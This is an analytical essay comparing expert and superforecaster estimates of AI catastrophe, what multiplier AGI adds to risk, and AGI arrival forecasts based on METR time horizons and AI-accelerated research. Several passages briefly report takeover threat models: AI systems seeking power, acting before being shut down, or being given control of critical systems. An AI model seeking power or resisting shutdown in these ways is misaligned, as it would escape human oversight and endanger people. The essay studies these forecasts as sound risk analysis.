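Averages give a lot of weight to the most worried experts. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8%, though none of them believes anything close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the typical expert's estimate may have been quite far from the average.

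The answer format may have pushed the figures up too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely might still give it a few points to be safe. This could help explain why all 24 risks came out above 5%, even with safeguards. One of those risks is exposure to toxic content, for which a catastrophe would mean something like civil war or a global breakdown of trust.

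If the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues reasonably warn against combining the figures, because the same disaster could count under several headings. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This overlap also means that the 18 risks above 10% are not all separate dangers.

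The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Some members nominated themselves, and people may be especially concerned about the risks they study. Among people invited directly or referred by a colleague, only 20% of those the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Estimates that could be off by a factor of ten may still help decide which dangers need attention, but they can't be used to check a claim of a tenfold increase.

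The ranking is somewhat more trustworthy than the percentages. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first and concentration of power second, much as in the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI came eighth among their concerns and twentieth by severity.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute had used a stricter definition in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Since forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median answers of the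 superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, almost as large as the tenfold increase in risk that AGI is claimed to cause. Their estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of 200.

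The AI experts' estimate of a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is also about one-sixtieth of the Delphi panel's highest figure. Much of that gap must come from the definitions, since the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity means some 800 million deaths. AI also improved a great deal between the two surveys. The tournament figures are medians, which largely ignore extreme answers. According to the discussion below *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one superforecaster initially gave a 21.9% chance of extinction by 2030. If the other 87 had given 0.0001%, the average would have been 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median.

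One reason to believe the superforecasters is their good records, though these are mostly for political and economic questions over short periods. The same summary reports that their forecasts of the price of computing and the cost of the largest AI training run had already turned out wrong. Another reason is that in both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts by that measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. But that fifth was five people, and the superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted one another well, which may just show that they know each other.

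Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The gap between the two groups remained. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that neither unequal information nor a lack of contact with opposing views could explain the disagreement, because the participants had shared plenty of information and spent plenty of time engaging with the other side.

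In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% among the AI experts who responded, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When Hadshar's colleagues had both groups assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high (6% against 1%). The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AGI would do, rather than whether it is coming.

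The teams' written reasons fit this reading. Sceptics argued that killing everybody would be extremely hard to organise, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. The other side answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once, that it could have a reason to act before anybody shut it down, and that people would give it control because it was more efficient. Forecasting records can't settle these points because nobody has yet seen what such a system would do.

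### From near certainty to almost nothing

Individual researchers differ even more than the two groups. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everybody at about 50%. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor supervision, say any rational estimate would be minuscule.

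MIRI is more pessimistic than Irving but gives no figure. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Two of MIRI's leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website says AI is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, though *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

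The blogger Scott Alexander's estimate falls between these positions. He mentions in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. Hadshar lists Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and a writer named Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction by the same year. Irving's figure is 100,000 times Fodor's. Forecasters also disagree. The group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first, whereas the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity.

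Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, shows how he reached his number. He multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous steps have happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
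4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than about $1 trillion of damage (65%).

> 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Someone who agreed with every step except the third, and put that at 4%, would get a total of 1.4%. A tenfold disagreement about the total can therefore come from a single judgement about how hard it is to make AI safe, and that judgement has the least evidence behind it.

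Some critics think nobody should state such probabilities. In September 2026, an Anthropic whistleblower put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* responded that people in AI companies were assigning probabilities without any framework, and that most of them knew very little about the fields where they expected the disaster to start. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions differ so widely because "we are clueless", so the predictions tell us little about the world.

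This criticism is largely right about precision. Irving says he claims none and uses 50% to convey that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. But not knowing the probability is no reason to think it is low, so anyone who rejects 50% as baseless should reject "minuscule" for the same reason. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with saying that nobody has a clue. Hattiangadi and colleagues have good reasons to doubt that the Hugging Face break-in makes extinction likely, but those reasons do not show that extinction is nearly impossible.

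### What happens to the forecasts if AGI arrives

None of these probabilities shows how much AGI would multiply the risk. Irving's 50% would be a tenfold increase if he thought AI weaker than human beings had a 5% chance of killing everyone, but a 500-fold increase if he thought that chance was 0.1%. The Delphi panel rated the next five years without being told whether to assume AGI. TIME reports that in an older survey by the research group AI Impacts, nearly half of 731 leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, but this result includes no estimate of the risk without AGI.

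To compute a multiplier, we need the same people to answer the same question twice, once assuming AGI and once assuming no AGI. The follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament comes closest, but only for extinction. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would.

| Group | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | Ratio |
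|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 4.4 |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 3 |

These ratios are too low in one respect, because the first column already includes the possibility that AGI arrives. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. We can use this to estimate the risk they saw without it:

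> 0.225% = (13% × 1%) + (87% × risk without AGI)

The risk without AGI comes to about 0.11%, so the risk with AGI is about nine times as high. This is close to the tenfold claim, but the result is fragile.

The main problem is that the first column counts only extinction caused by AI, while the second counts extinction from any cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as the later figure that assumed AGI. Comparing those two figures gives a ratio of 1, which would mean that AGI adds no risk. This comparison is also imperfect, because the tournament median includes people who skipped the follow-up survey, and those who answered it had given lower figures for AI. The true ratio for the superforecasters could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 and the ratio given by the two columns.

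The equation can also fail for medians even when it holds for each person's own answers. If the AI experts' median chance of AGI by 2070 was above one third, the equation would put their risk of catastrophe without AGI below zero, which is impossible.

The ratio also depends on the wording. When the survey replaced AGI with AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, the experts' figure fell from 6% to 3%, which cut their ratio from 3 to 1.5. Extending the period to 2200 raises the superforecasters' figure with AGI from 1% to 3%, or 13 times the original 0.225%, but part of that increase comes from the additional century.

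"Without AGI" describes a world where AI has not fully replaced human labour by 2070, but may have improved for decades beyond today's systems, and where AGI may still arrive before 2100. If such AI is more dangerous than today's, the multiplier from today's baseline would be larger than the survey suggests.

A better survey would ask each person how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by a given date, and how likely if it does not. The researchers could then divide each person's first answer by the second and take the median of those ratios. They could repeat the questions for fraud, cyberattacks and epidemics, where the answers might be very different.

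## When experts expect AGI, and why they disagree

In 2022, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on a newer panel run by the institute gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If AGI did arrive, the median forecast was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so some of the change may come from wording. Experts still disagree widely. Some expect AGI in 2027, others well after 2050, and a minority think it already exists.

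### The forecasts at the end of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation.

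The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

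Two other sources are less formal. On Metaculus, anyone can forecast when one system will pass a fixed set of tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small survey by the news site Cybernews, which asked researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

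| Respondents | When asked | What AI must be able to do | Median date, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
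| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | Pass a fixed set of tests | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | Match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists; another 44% say within five years |

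The panel's dates seem early because they assume AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't. If we include that chance, AGI is as likely as not by about 2057. That is when the panel's conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), assuming a straight line between the experts' estimates of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Company leaders tend to expect AGI sooner than the people in these surveys. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has put it at about 2030. Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research restated that prediction in a testable form and judged it unlikely to come true (*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert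 AI Panel*). The leaders have seen unreleased models, but they also gain if investors believe them.

The best-known sceptics more often reject the premises behind forecasts of early AGI than offer a rival date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the story in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

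### What counts as arrival

Some of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to pass the full set of tests in October 2032, and an easier set, for what the site calls "weakly general" AI, in August 2028. The stricter definition therefore adds about four years to the forecast. If AGI already exists, as 22% of researchers in the Cybernews survey think, its risk is already part of today's risk, and the multiplier is 1.

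Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, though. The panel defined AGI as covering only non-physical work, while AI Impacts asked about every task. The panel's milestone is easier and should come first, yet its experts expect it in 2050, while AI Impacts' researchers expect the harder one in 2042. The two groups must also disagree about something else, or answer differently for reasons that have little to do with AI.

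AI Impacts' own results support the second possibility. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably also automate every occupation, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people picture software when asked about "tasks" and surgeons and plumbers when asked about "occupations". The change of wording moved the date by more than the difference between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the panel's experts.

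Panelists must also predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its account of an earlier question that also asked panelists to predict a later verdict. A footnote to the 2026 results adds to the confusion by defining AGI as a system that outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

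Even if experts agreed on a definition of AGI, their forecasts would not give a precise date. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2026, the median expert saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065, if it came this century.

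### How METR measures progress

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often start from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled people do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. The set has more than a hundred tasks, some of which take a person only seconds.
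2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, where the curve gives 80%, is shorter.

The curve has this form, where k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

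If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, k is about 0.86, and the model should succeed at a 50-hour task about 20% of the time. These hours measure how long a task takes a human, so the model might finish in minutes.

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability. If a model solves nearly every task, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few long tasks. METR therefore warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

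In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR researcher reports that the results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models have approached the top of the range. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. That error is small for forecasting, because if horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by about six weeks.

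### One extrapolation at two speeds

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Extrapolating that trend, it concluded that within five years agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more long tasks. Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error, but recent growth looked much faster, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put it closer to tenfold a year. In April, the AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened the doubling time they used from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

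The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer task is:

> doublings = log₂(target length ÷ 3.1 hours)

A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away. That takes about 37 months if each doubling takes four months, and 65 months if each takes seven.

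| Task completed 80% of the time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |

The dates in both columns are far earlier than 2050, so the doubling time cannot explain most of the disagreement. A person who expects AGI in 2050 must think the trend will slow, or that AI that reaches the bottom row would still be well short of AGI.

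The panel's experts seem to expect a slowdown. They predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which fits a doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. (These medians come from separate questions, so together they may not reflect any one person's view.) The forum post about tenfold growth also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they devote to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing so fast.

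Others think the trend will speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year project without many new skills, so later doublings may be easier for AI too. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a model would reach tasks that take a working year in about 25 months instead of 37. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call disagreement about this a serious weakness of the method, because modest differences in the assumed speedup lead to vastly different dates.

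They also admit that nobody knows how long the horizon would need to be. Their milestone was a system so useful that a company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give it up. In April, the group's forecasters lowered the horizon they thought this milestone required from three years of work to one. This change alone brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, and by about 11 months if they double every seven. In August, Lifland and his colleagues said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

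The kind of task makes an even bigger difference. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or between 17 and 30 months of progress. He had expected a factor of only about four, and he counts this among his clearest errors.

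Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. By 2018, models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work. METR's tasks are much more realistic, but they are still self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of a manager's or nurse's work. This is a good reason not to read "one working year" in the table as "can replace an employee", but it doesn't show how much longer AGI would take.

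### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, with each gain helping to produce the next. By earlier estimates, this feedback was too weak to sustain itself. In November 2026, METR gave forecasters new evidence in a report on Anthropic, attributing most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

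Doubling the pace of progress would bring AGI much sooner, even if the pace never increased again. Suppose someone expected AGI in 2050, which is 24 years away at the old pace. At twice the pace, the same progress would take 12 years, and AGI would arrive in 2038. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives dates between 2034 and 2044. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered six months before METR's report, so its next forecasts may well put AGI earlier.

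Lifland and colleagues go much further. They take the report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations in which it had happened by then, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, which extend trends in the company's research automation or in staff's reports of their own productivity, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

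The February date deserves the least weight. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the world may be moving faster than expected, but the model may also be wrong, and the few histories that match may not be a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and his colleagues call their analysis of the model's error highly preliminary. They also found that the dates moved later when they required the histories to match the smaller speed-up of May 2026. The simpler methods avoid this problem but assume that recent trends will continue for another year.

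METR's measurement has weaknesses. Anthropic's index of ability covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

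Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

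Forecasters who broadly accept METR's result still draw different conclusions from it, mainly because they disagree about how long the acceleration will last. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

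### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of AI researchers in which 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Forecasters often cite it as evidence against early dates. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said that current methods are enough, and 26% said that they might be. The second survey suggests that serious doubt is still common, but the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people and the second was small.

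People can have this doubt and still expect AGI soon. In the same survey, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, while 52% think it needs a breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents hold both views. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. If AI is already speeding up research, a missing idea may delay AGI less than it once would have.

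Events since March 2025 have partly supported each side. The doubters' claim was specifically about scaling, and METR did not find that faster growth in the computing power used for training drove the acceleration at Anthropic, so better methods apparently mattered. But if current approaches were close to a dead end, progress would probably have slowed by now. METR saw no significant obstacle to another year of progress in algorithms, computing or data, although Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

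The recent paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The paper estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and that it is much better than earlier models at puzzles that require several steps in sequence. This weakens the claim that such models reach answers only by writing out one step at a time. The test gives little evidence about whether they can learn on the job or handle physical work, which may be harder.

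### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AGI have moved in both directions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, put that date at 2061, and its later surveys put it at 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and the biggest change came in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. The experts surveyed in 2026 gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2012 and 2013.

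No forecast of when AGI will arrive has yet been confirmed, but people have also forecast many smaller steps, and their errors have mostly been to underestimate the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Experts also expected AI to match virologists on a laboratory test years later than it did. The researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra had predicted in 2026 that models answering without written reasoning would reach a 30-minute time horizon by the end of the decade, but Astra seems to have reached it by September. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who generally expects fast progress, had predicted that AI would speed up research by 1.15 to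 1.3 times during 2026.

Forecasts of what AI would do in the world have more often erred the other way, by expecting change too soon. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says this pace was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing. By publication, the group expected later dates. At the turn of the year, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to "around 2030", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. According to a grading quoted on Second Thoughts, the boost AI gave to people's work had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level but has since passed it.

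Then the dates moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and in November, he and his colleagues said it would probably arrive in 2027. The milestones differ, so these dates do not form a single series. Still, forecasters who revise their dates by a year or more within months cannot know the arrival date to within a year. They deserve credit for publishing their revisions, since most people who make such predictions don't.

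This record is a reason to distrust anyone who rules out early dates because AI has so far to go, since that argument would have been wrong about most of the tests above. It gives less support to 2027 specifically, because AI can pass a test early without replacing a workforce early, and forecasters have been too optimistic about AI's practical effects.

### How the date changes the risk

The same AGI system would be riskier if it arrived sooner, because people would have less time to prepare. Suppose AGI would raise some risk to 20 times today's level without new safeguards. Suppose also that people, making steady progress, would need ten years to build safeguards that remove 80% of that risk. If AGI arrives after one year, the safeguards remove 8% and the risk is still about 18 times today's. After four years it is about 14 times, and after ten years, 4 times. The date matters most where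 defences take a long time to build, as with vaccine production and replacing hospitals' old equipment. It matters least where nobody is building defences, since the extra time would go unused.

The date of AGI's arrival also affects how people experience a given increase in risk. If a risk rises tenfold between 2026 and AGI, it roughly triples every year if AGI arrives in 2028, but grows by only 10% a year if AGI arrives in 2050. Institutions cope with 10% annual growth in ordinary fraud or traffic. When growth is gradual, the baseline rises with the risk. Somebody who compared AGI in 2050 with the AI of 2049 would find a multiplier of 1.1 and might conclude that AGI had changed almost nothing, although the risk was ten times that of 2026.

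If AGI arrives later, the risk it adds comes later too, but AGI isn't necessarily less dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% before AGI and 1% afterwards, whenever AGI arrives. AGI then multiplies the yearly risk by 10, but the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on AGI's arrival date and the period considered.

| AGI arrives at the start of | Chance of catastrophe, 2027–2036 | Chance of catastrophe, 2027–2100 |
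|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8.7% | 52% |
| 2042 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 2050 | 1.0% | 41% |

The early date makes a catastrophe almost nine times as likely over the next decade, but only about 1.25 times as likely over the rest of the century. Two people who agree about how dangerous AGI is can therefore disagree about how urgent the danger is, because they expect AGI at different times.

The median date is a poor basis for estimating near-term risk when a person is unsure when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives a 20% chance to AGI in 2028 and an 80% chance to AGI in 2050 has a median of 2050, for which the table gives a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next decade. Weighting the rows for both dates by their probabilities gives 2.5%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the 20% chance of AGI in 2028.
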